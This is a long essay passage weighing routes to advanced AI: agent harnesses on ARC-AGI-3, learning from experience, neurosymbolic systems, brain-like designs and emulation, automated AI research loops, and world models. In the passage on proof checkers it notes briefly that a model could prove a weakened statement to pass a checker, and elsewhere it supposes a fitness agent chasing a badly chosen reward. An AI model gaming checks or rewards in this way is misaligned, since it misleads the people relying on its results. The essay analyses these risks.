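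Other teams had already found that memory and planning software make a large difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of preserving reasoning and condensing history in an earlier model. NVIDIA (2026) reported raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with a fuller agent system. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened in the game, and use it to plan. They reported 99% on the public games, although they replayed low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better score.

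Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, argues that the surrounding software produced the near-perfect result, and notes that ARC Prize later revised five of its metrics. This is a good reason to compare models only on the standard setup, but a weaker reason to dismiss the result, since anyone who uses an agent gets the software too.

The same method works for smaller systems. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, ran an open-weight model on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tried short sequences of actions and recorded which rules it had confirmed and which ideas it had ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training any weights on the test games.

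These scores are strong evidence that a system with frozen weights can learn efficiently from new experience. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton used a video of an infant exploring its toys to illustrate what language models lacked, and ARC-AGI-3 requires models to explore an unfamiliar environment. But each game is short and its rules fit on a page or two of notes, so the scores are much weaker evidence about learning a profession over several years. They also can't show how much a model practiced on similar games during training.

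### Who decides the reward

The rules of a game define success, but most real situations have no score. Transformer points out that in open-ended situations it is often hard to tell which action deserves a reward.

Silver and Sutton propose that a second neural network should compute the reward from measurements that suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they are, and the network would adjust the combination, so a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of learning. Silver and Sutton distinguish this from ordinary human ratings because the user judges results, just as someone who has eaten a cake can rate it better than an expert who has only read the recipe.

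This answer is reasonable for goals with quick, visible results, but much less convincing when the user can't see what went wrong. A fitness agent might learn to recommend exercise that raises the step count today but damages the user's knees in ten years, and the user would report being satisfied the whole time. Silver and Sutton accept that their method doesn't guarantee the right goal, and the danger that an agent will pursue a badly chosen reward is a serious objection to this route.

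Long delays between an action and its reward also cause a technical problem. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004% of its value. Developers can move the factor closer to 1, but the agent's estimates of future reward then depend on many more uncertain events.

### Slow and expensive trials

Learning from experience can take a great deal of it. Someone who played ten games of chess a day for 50 years would play 182,500 games, while AlphaZero played about 240 times as many. Transformer notes that Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation but still makes odd mistakes.

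This need for data is a severe limit outside a simulator. If each of AlphaZero's 44 million games had been an experiment that took a day, 1,000 laboratories working in parallel would have needed 120 years. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical trials, such as those in drug development, take time. They see a possible benefit, because the delay could slow down AI systems that improve themselves.

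A simulator removes the delay but brings back the problem of realism. The two men's companies seem to be taking different approaches to this. Ineffable plans to teach its system in a world built for the purpose, whereas Sutton's big world hypothesis implies that every simulator leaves out most of what matters. Software, where language models already learn, is the easiest place to avoid choosing between speed and realism, because an agent can run real code using few resources and see immediately whether it works.

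### Starting from human text

Supporters of language models reply that these systems are already trained with reinforcement learning at scale, so nobody has to choose between human data and experience. Silver and Sutton partly agree. In their essay, they cite DeepSeek's reasoning model as an early sign of the change they predict.

Pretraining on human data also helps an agent learn far more from experience. Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row, with ten options each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in ten billion attempts, so it almost never receives a reward to learn from. If pretraining raises the probability of each correct choice to one half, the agent succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. AlphaZero avoided this problem because one side wins most games even when both play badly, but few real tasks provide rewards so often to an unskilled agent.

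The reply doesn't fully answer the objection about continual learning, because most reinforcement learning still ends before release, but developers can change that. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported in 2025 that it was retraining the model behind its code suggestions several times a day, with rewards based on whether programmers accepted each suggestion. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. The model does one narrow job with instant feedback, but it began as a language model trained on human text and now learns from real consequences after release.

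## The case for symbolic structure and for copying the brain

Pretraining on human text is one way to give a learning system a head start. Some researchers want to build one into the system's design, because they think human minds contain structure that general training can't supply efficiently. Supporters of neurosymbolic AI want to add explicit concepts and rules to neural networks. Others hope to find the brain's design principles or copy its wiring.

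### How AlphaGeometry divides the work

The clearest example of a neurosymbolic system is DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. Its symbolic engine is a program that applies fixed rules of geometry to the known facts until it can deduce nothing more. Many proofs also need a point that isn't in the original diagram, and there are infinitely many to choose from, so a small language model suggests one.

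Suppose the task is to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C:

1. The engine deduces what it can from AB = AC, but doesn't reach the goal.
2. The language model suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC.
3. The engine now knows that BD = DC. Triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, so all three pairs of sides match. The triangles are therefore congruent, and the angles at B and C are equal.

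If the engine had failed again, the model would have suggested another point.

The model learned to do this without human proofs. A program generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, the engine deduced what followed, and the program traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. When a proof used a point that had no part in the statement being proved, the model learned to suggest that point. Trinh and colleagues then tested several combinations on 30 olympiad problems:

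| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Engine alone | 14 |
| Engine with GPT-4's suggestions | 15 |
| Engine with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

A year later, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that an improved version solved 42 of 50 problems, while its engine alone solved 16.

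The engine can work only on problems that somebody has translated into its formal language. Even the improved language couldn't express 12% of the olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, including those about inequalities or three-dimensional shapes. Everyday knowledge is much harder to formalise. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes Cyc, a project that began in 1984 and now holds more than 25 million statements, such as "people love their children". Many such statements have exceptions, and the roboticist Leslie Kaelbling calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

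### Marcus's case for variables and rules

Gary Marcus has argued since 2001 for combining neural networks with symbolic systems. His premise, stated in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, is that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalisation, while symbolic systems are the reverse.

Marcus gives an example in his book *The Algebraic Mind*. A simple network is trained to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which all end in 0. Given 1111, it outputs 1110, because the unit for the last digit was never trained to produce a 1. A person would notice the rule "output = input", which works for any number because the input is a variable. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus adds that AI systems need something like database records for individual people and objects, to keep track of them as they change. He accepts that a neural network might implement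 this machinery.

Explicit structure can reduce the amount of data a system needs. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher quoted in the Scientific American article, built a system that answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. A network recognises the objects and a symbolic program works out the relations. Mao says a pure network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the combined system needs a tenth as many, and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. But while a programmer can easily list the relations between a few balls and cubes, nobody has such a list for running a business.

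Sutton objects that hand-built structure eventually holds a system back. He told *Nature* that adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Defenders of symbolic structure point to Stockfish, the chess program that AlphaZero beat. Stockfish has since added a neural network to its symbolic search through possible moves and is now the strongest chess program. That is a fair reply for chess, where the rules are exact and never change.

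### Language models that use proof checkers

Language models can now do much of the work that once seemed to need a specialised symbolic system. In 2023, Marcus and Cyc's founder, Doug Lenat, reported that GPT-3 could not reliably translate an English sentence into Cyc's logic. One of its translations had a date touching a blue object. By November 2026, Claude had helped produce 17 million lines of valid Lean code for the Riemann proof.

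The mathematical olympiad shows the same change. DeepMind's 2024 entry relied on AlphaProof, in which a network proposes proof steps and Lean checks them. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry. Experts first had to translate the problems into Lean, and the computation took days. A year later, according to Google DeepMind (2025), a Gemini model reached gold-medal standard within the 4.5-hour time limit, working entirely in ordinary language.

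General models now also compete with systems trained specially for formal proof. *ProofGap* (2026) tested both kinds on single missing steps in proofs. Within eight attempts, the weakest general model filled 65% of the gaps and the best specialised prover filled about 40%. However, two of the general models lost their lead in another comparison in the paper. *LEAP* (2026) found that general models can match specialised ones if they receive Lean's error messages and can try again.

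Whether a language model that uses Lean is neurosymbolic depends on how broadly one uses the word. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus applies it to AlphaProof, any model that runs code, and Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code. He bases the claim about Claude Code on leaked source code, which includes a 3,167-line component full of if-then rules. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) describes the field as a "broad church".

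This definition is too broad to separate the symbolic route from its rivals, since almost all software contains if-then rules. Silver, who co-wrote the AlphaProof paper, treats that same system as evidence for learning from experience. The source of these systems' recent gains is more informative. Lean can check a proof but can't find a hard one unaided, so the gains have come mostly from better networks. In AlphaGeometry too, replacing GPT-4 with a model trained for the task raised the score from 15 to 25 with the same symbolic engine.

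Checkers remain valuable because they provide certainty. They also need safeguards, since a model could prove an easier statement than the one it was given. *Eureka* (2026) describes a tool called Comparator that blocks weakened statements, unfinished steps and extra assumptions. All this strongly supports giving language models formal tools, but it does little to support Marcus's older claim that the learning system itself needs built-in variables and records.

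### Can a system with fixed weights form new concepts?

Yuan Cao's case for symbolic structure is more about invention than reliability. He told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a net that developers can weave more densely but that will always have small holes. He thinks people get beyond what they know by continually revising a graph of concepts, and that this may be how our ancestors arrived at ideas such as number and entropy. A program with such a graph could add a node for a new concept, link it to old ones and use it in later reasoning. His company, Unreasonable, says its technology combines language models with "a map of relationships" to generate scientific hypotheses.

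The company's early demonstration doesn't show that the graph is necessary. An engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem and got a similar answer that looked passable to them, though neither is an engineer. Scientists have published research on such lattices for decades, so the idea was probably in the model's training data.

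Cao's argument from fixed weights also has a gap. A computer's processor never changes, yet it can run programs that nobody imagined when engineers designed it. A language model with fixed weights can likewise define a new concept in its notes or in Lean and then reason with it. Fixed weights may make the model bad at finding *useful* concepts, but experiments would have to test that.

A fair test would run the same language model with and without the concept graph, using the same amount of computation each time. The symbolic route would be ahead if the version with the graph repeatedly made discoveries that experiments confirmed and the other version missed. A test of Marcus's claim should use work that has no ready-made checker, such as advising on unfamiliar contracts. The claim would be supported if the system with built-in structure made far fewer errors on kinds of cases absent from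 training.

### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects human-level AI to come from a brain-like design that he set out in a series of essays in 2022. He divides the brain into two systems. The learning system, which includes the cortex and cerebellum, makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. In his view, it starts with almost no knowledge and acquires all its useful content during life. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits that determine what a person finds rewarding or unpleasant.

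Suppose a hungry person remembers some cake in the kitchen:

1. The cortex produces a thought, "go and get the cake".
2. Other parts of the learning system predict how the steering system would react if the person acted on it. They might predict a sweet taste.
3. The steering system combines these predictions with information about the body, such as hunger, and sends back a reward signal. A high reward keeps the thought in place and leads to action, and a low one makes the cortex try another thought.
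4. When the person eats, the steering system detects real sugar, and the predictions improve.

This is a form of reinforcement learning with a world model. The inborn part supplies the goals but not the knowledge. It may also direct attention. Within minutes of birth, newborns prefer to look at blobs arranged like a face. A crude inborn detector could make a baby look at people long before its cortex can recognise anyone.

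In a machine, engineers would write the learning algorithm and the reward circuits, and the system would learn everything else. Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that such a system would not depend on training data for its abilities and would need very little computation to go from a random start to AGI. This is one reason he forecasts a sudden takeoff. He doesn't expect refinements of today's models to reduce the computation needed by that much. He roughly estimates that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer design itself, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold.

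The best evidence for Byrnes's view is that children need so little data. By a common estimate, a child hears at most 100 million words by the age of 13, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many. This shows only that a data-efficient method exists. Nobody knows the cortex's learning algorithm, so Byrnes can't show that it would need little computing power. Some developmental psychologists also think that infants are born with knowledge about objects and numbers. If they are right, engineers would have to build in much more than rewards.

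Byrnes's route would be clearly ahead if a system that started with random weights and no human text learned to talk and solve unfamiliar problems from about as much experience as a child has. Even reaching the level of a three-year-old would be remarkable, because no language model has learned that much from so little experience.

### What Marblestone thinks neuroscience could add

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist who runs Convergent Research, makes a more cautious case. In a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, he proposed that the brain trains different areas on different objectives, which change as a person grows up. A language model has a single objective throughout pretraining. Neuroscience might therefore contribute a better set of training objectives, even if engineers keep their existing networks.

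Marblestone told Transformer that people's advantage as learners may be limited to the things that matter in human life. An inborn interest in faces helps a child understand other people, but it wouldn't help an AI predict how a protein folds. He also accepts that scaled-up language models can do a great deal, and warns that a design based on neuroscience might be dangerous.

Neuroscience has sometimes confirmed ideas that AI researchers already had. Sutton and Andrew Barto described temporal-difference learning mathematically years before neuroscientists recognised something very like it in the brain's dopamine system. Marblestone's view would gain much more support if researchers found a previously unknown objective in the brain, added it to an ordinary network and cut the data the network needed by a factor of a hundred, and if that advantage held as the network grew.

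### Scanning, reconstructing and simulating a brain

Whole-brain emulation would copy a brain without first working out its principles. It has three steps:

1. **Scan.** Researchers stain a brain with heavy metals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them with an electron microscope.
2. **Reconstruct.** Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and through how many synapses.
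3. **Simulate.** A program calculates the activity of every neuron and passes its signals along the connections.

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains the simplest kind of simulation, which Shiu and colleagues applied to a fruit fly in 2024. Each model neuron has a voltage that drifts back to a resting level. When a neuron fires, it changes the voltage of each neuron it connects to by the number of synapses between them times a constant. Suppose the constant is 0.3 millivolts, two neurons share ten synapses, and the second neuron fires at 7 millivolts above rest. Each signal from the first adds 3 millivolts, so three signals in quick succession make the second fire. If the signals arrive too far apart, the voltage drifts back toward rest between them and the second neuron doesn't fire.

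Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties and still reproduced some simple behaviour. But a connectome doesn't record the exact strength of each synapse, its delay or the electrical properties of each cell. Researchers could estimate these by recording activity in a living brain, but *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* notes that no experiment has captured individual signals from more than 95% of an animal's neurons at once. Another assessment, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, therefore treats scanning a brain and turning the scan into a working emulation as separate problems.

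### What the simulated flies can do

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. Its simulation used 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses to move a virtual body, which walked and groomed its antennae. But the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress". Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) points out that the fly can't form memories because nothing in the simulation changes the connections between its neurons.

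Lifelike movement is also poor evidence that a model copies a brain faithfully. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another team showed that a network based on a worm's connectome could control a virtual fly's body, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Deep learning can fit a controller to a body even when the controller's wiring comes from a different animal.

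Better maps have followed, including one of a male fly's brain and nerve cord that Google Research announced on 3 September in *A connectomics milestone*. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 166,691 neurons. The nerve cord carries signals to and from the body, so a simulation can now include much more of the path from sensing to movement. Members of the public soon had simulated flies playing video games, but Mineault found that most of these demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of a fly that played *Beat Saber* said it had overlearned one track and made little use of what it saw.

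### From a fly to a human brain

Researchers have mapped only a small part of a mouse's brain in comparable detail. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 1/500 of the brain's volume. The map includes about 200,000 cells and 500 million synapses. The team had also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the mapped neurons while the mouse watched videos, which helps to connect wiring with activity.

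| Brain | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly (female) | 139,255 | about 50 million |
| Mouse | about 70 million | hundreds of billions |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 100 trillion |

A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's and two million times as many synapses. The male fly's map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take about 23 million years, so tracing would have to become almost fully automatic. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* shows the cost per neuron falling from about $16,000 in 1986 towards $1 by 2030. At $1, a human map would still cost $86 billion, excluding the cost of simulation.

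Fly and human brains differ in more than size. Mineault notes that wiring determines much of what a fly does and varies little between flies, whereas learning shapes much more of how a mammal's cortex works. A human emulation would therefore need accurate synapse strengths, which hold much of what the person has learned, and the rules for how those strengths change. Success with flies gives little evidence of whether researchers can obtain either.

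The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* considers faithful emulation of animals with under a million neurons plausible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. A convincing result would be a simulated fly that learned to avoid a smell paired with an electric shock as quickly as a live fly does, without being tuned on that task. But even a perfect emulation of a mouse brain couldn't do work such as drafting a contract, so this route could overtake language models at cognitive work only with something close to a human brain. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts that a few decades away, long after DeepMind's founders expect AGI.

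## The case that automated AI research will find what is missing

A working copy of a human brain may be decades away, but nobody has to wait for it, or bet on any other design, if machines can take over the search. People who expect this think AI systems that are good enough at AI research will try brain-like designs, world models and ideas no person has had, and keep whatever works. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want to automate their own research to speed up progress, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

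The plan doesn't require human-level AI at the start, because an automated researcher only has to be good at AI research, even if it can't do other jobs, such as running a school. AI research also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, since much of it is programming and many experiments produce a clear numerical result within hours.

### How the feedback loop works

Software efficiency is how much a system can do with a given amount of computing power. When the researchers are software, doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many of them to look for the next gain. But improvements get harder to find, because researchers make the easy ones first.

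Which effect wins depends on a quantity called r. Each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done so far, yields r doublings of software efficiency. If both start at 1,

efficiency = (cumulative effort)^r

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed number of chips, and its automated researchers would need 12 months to repeat all past research. Assume for simplicity that they benefit from new methods only after completing each doubling of effort.

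| Doubling of effort | Time if r = 1.5 | Efficiency afterwards | Time if r = 0.5 | Efficiency afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 2.8 | 12 months | 1.4 |
| Second | 8.5 months | 8 | 17 months | 2 |
| Third | 6 months | 23 | 24 months | 2.8 |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 64 | 34 months | 4 |

The second doubling takes twice as much work as the first. If r is 1.5, the laboratory has 2.8 times as many researchers by then, so the second doubling takes less time than the first. If r is 0.5, it has only 1.4 times as many, so progress continues but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 12 months.

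If r stayed at 1.5, there would be infinitely many doublings within 41 months. That can't happen, so r would have to fall as methods approached their physical limits. The loop could still take AI past human level before then.

### The shortage of chips for experiments

The calculation above treats research as pure thought, but researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, and the chips for this take years to design and manufacture. If a laboratory suddenly had a million automated researchers, most of them might have to wait to use the same machines.

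Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to estimate how much this matters:

speed-up of research = (speed-up of labour)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If researchers become 2.83 times as productive but compute stays the same, research moves only 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace takes 3.5 times as much labour.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling a company's overall rate of progress takes about ten times as much research labour, though she calls this figure very uncertain. Capabilities grow through better methods and larger training runs. If the growth of training runs doesn't speed up, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Cotra gives labour and experiments equal weight, so labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to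 nine times. She raises the estimate to about ten because faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers 1.6 times as productive and progress about 1.2 times as fast.

A fixed stock of chips also makes it harder for the feedback loop to accelerate. With Greenblatt's weights, doubling the number of automated researchers then multiplies the speed of research by only 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the loop accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. An r of 1.5 is no longer enough, and the four doublings in the table would take 12, 13.6, 15.3 and 17.3 months.

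Supporters of the loop reply that better methods also let each experiment use less compute, so the same chips can run more experiments. If the compute needed for every experiment fell at the same rate, the condition would go back to r above 1. This reply works for small tests, but less well if researchers can judge a new method only by trying it near the size of the largest models. Supporters also reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. Compute is also growing. Kwa says it triples every year. With these weights, that multiplies research by about 1.6 a year even without help from AI.

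### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The history of algorithmic progress gives some idea of r. Researchers usually measure this progress as the yearly fall in training compute needed to reach a given level of performance. In an older estimate, Epoch AI found that this compute halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the rate at about sixfold. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To find out how much compute alone contributes, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, where each family shared one training method. On average, multiplying compute by *e* (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. The best models were gaining another 0.297 points a year that extra compute could not explain.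 Reaching the same gain through compute would take a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the first number. Two of the Llama families imply a four- or fivefold gain a year, and the third implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones, they got about ninefold.

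Estimates of how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability are higher still, often well above tenfold a year. A developer who is catching up already knows the goal is possible and can train a small model on the answers of a larger one. Developers advancing the frontier have neither advantage, so these estimates are weak evidence of how quickly automated researchers would find something new.

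*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Byrnes, explains a problem that Hans Gundlach and colleagues found with the older estimate. A few changes save more compute the larger the model is. The main ones are the transformer, which replaced an older network design called the LSTM in language models, and the better balance between parameters and data that came with Chinchilla. For example, if the transformer saved a factor of 5 at the scale of 2018 and 50 at the scale of 2025, the usual method would record a tenfold gain between those years even with no improvements after 2018. Five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, including improvements to the tokenizer, together gave a gain of less than 1.5-fold.

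As a check, Byrnes cites the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, which fell nearly 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later. He attributes about sixfold of that to cheaper hardware. The remaining hundredfold is 1.9-fold a year, and he guesses that better data was the largest part of it. He estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm alone contributed less than tenfold since 2018, or only about 1.3-fold a year.

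Kaplan, who works at Anthropic, takes a very different view. He wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had assumed. That figure matters for laws that set thresholds in training compute. Byrnes and Kaplan can both be right if most of the gain came from data and reinforcement learning, which Byrnes leaves out of his low figure. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the objection about chips.

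These disagreements lead to different estimates of r. Suppose, for illustration, that cumulative research effort has doubled every year. A 1.3-fold yearly gain would then mean an r of 0.4, a threefold gain 1.6 and a sixfold gain 2.6. The lowest is too small for the loop to accelerate under any assumption, and the highest is large enough even with a fixed stock of chips. The middle value falls between the two conditions, so whether the loop accelerates would depend on how much experiments hold research back. We therefore can't tell from the historical estimates whether the loop would accelerate.

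### Signs of a speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more direct evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

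The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the increase at 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

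Outsiders can't check the most important claim, that AI caused the faster progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The acceleration alone is weak evidence that AI caused it. Ho and colleagues found an acceleration of almost the same size, 1.95-fold, in the spring of 2024, when AI could do far less research. Their method also showed an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. METR had much more evidence than a single curve, but only Anthropic and METR know how convincing the rest is.

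Kwa used the amount of code merged to estimate how much AI has raised output. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI didn't help with the other half, a standard economic model implies that output rose by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. The gain is smaller if AI writes longer code for the same purpose or if people ask for programs they hardly need. If AI's code is 1.83 times as long as a person's, for example, the factor falls to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he says some of his colleagues disagree.

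Staff at Anthropic report much larger gains, about fourfold in spring 2026 and twelvefold by the autumn. Such reports probably overstate the gains by a lot. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the experiment has become difficult to repeat because many developers now refuse to do some of the work without AI (METR 2026).

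Cotra's tenfold figure is much closer to what the staff say than to Kwa's estimate. Either METR's doubling, Kwa's figure or Cotra's model of how labour turns into progress must be wrong. Kwa wrote in July, before the newest models, so real improvement since then may explain part of the gap.

### Choosing experiments well

Choosing better experiments relieves a shortage of chips in a way that writing code faster doesn't. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting pretraining data and fine-tuning a model. The model under test decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate coding agent, the same one for every participant, runs the experiments. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end chip.

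Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and paid them to read up on the field beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt became the baseline. If the baseline expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

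Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Each of its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. On Greenblatt's weights, using experimental compute 2.3 times as effectively would speed up research by about 45%, if the advantage held across all of a laboratory's work.

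The models' final scores rose less dramatically, doubling relative to the experts' about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. Recent models have become much quicker at reaching an expert's final score but only gradually better at exceeding it, because results improve more slowly as a task goes on. A model can reach the expert's score in half the time and then improve only a little further.

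Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecast, the AI Futures Model. The forecast's probability that better research judgment alone would sustain a runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and its median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call the substitution naive. It assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue, and that skill on short tasks with quick feedback carries over to frontier research.

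TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on, and models seem to be worse at deciding which problems deserve attention. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another about 77% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the results don't show whether a model that disagreed with the researchers had poor judgment or good reason to disagree.

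In another benchmark, from *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), models pick the better of two candidates at decision points in long research and engineering tasks. A model sees each pair in both orders and must pick correctly both times to get credit, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 59.7%, just ahead of GPT-5.5 with 59.5%.

Models can correct a poor choice when an experiment gives a clear score, which may be why they do so much better on TasteVal. A choice of research direction gets no such score for months or years. If models prefer their own ideas to better ones from people, an automated laboratory could keep funding the weaker ideas for a long time.

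### Refining language models or replacing them

The evidence so far is mostly about improving language models. That might be enough if the present design can reach human level, because automated researchers would then only have to improve it faster than people would. The claim that they will find whatever is missing is harder to support, because they would have to recognise a better approach before it looks better than the current one.

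Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the older design grew with scale, so an experiment on a small model would have understated it. Each attempt in TasteVal uses thousands of times less computation than Chinchilla's training. A researcher who relied on tests of that size would find many small refinements but could easily discard an architecture as important as the transformer. The shortage of chips is therefore probably a greater obstacle to finding a new paradigm than to improving the current one.

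Compute would be a much smaller obstacle if Byrnes is right that a brain-like system would need very little of it. Automated researchers could then test thousands of candidates on chips that laboratories already own. They would still need a way to tell which failed candidates were promising, since an early version of such a system might do worse than a language model on every existing test.

AI has already helped discover new reinforcement learning algorithms, as in Oh's 2025 work. In such a search, people choose the general form of the algorithm and the measure of success, and the machine explores the possibilities. People could likewise propose more unusual designs and leave the experiments to AI. This approach might produce a new paradigm before AI can devise one on its own.

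Some of the missing abilities also take a long time to test, no matter how capable the researcher is. To find out whether a system can learn a profession over a year without forgetting what it knew before, a laboratory needs either a year or a simulation good enough to replace one. Testing a robot that has to learn from real kitchens poses the same problem. Automated research should move fastest on whatever a computer can check overnight, but continual learning, the clearest gap in today's models, can only partly be checked that way.

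## Do language models already learn how the world works?

Automated researchers would have much less to find if language models already understood how the world works. Supporters of scaling think the models increasingly learn this by predicting text, but LeCun thinks they don't.

Part of the disagreement comes from the term "world model". Oh notes that researchers traditionally used it for an explicit model of what each action leads to, which a system can run forward to plan. Many now also use it for any internal representation that captures regularities in the data. Someone who credits a language model with a world model may therefore be making any of three claims:

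- Its internal state encodes facts about the world, such as where the pieces are on a game board.
- It uses those facts to produce its answers.
- The facts form a coherent whole that still works when the situation changes.

Experiments on small models have shown encoding and use quite clearly. Coherence is much rarer and seems to depend on the model's training data.

### The board inside an Othello model

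In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Each playable square was represented by one of 60 arbitrary tokens. After training on 20 million random games, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

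Memorisation can't explain this. When the team removed every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves and trained a new model, its error rate on games it had never seen was still only 0.02%. They then looked for the board inside the model:

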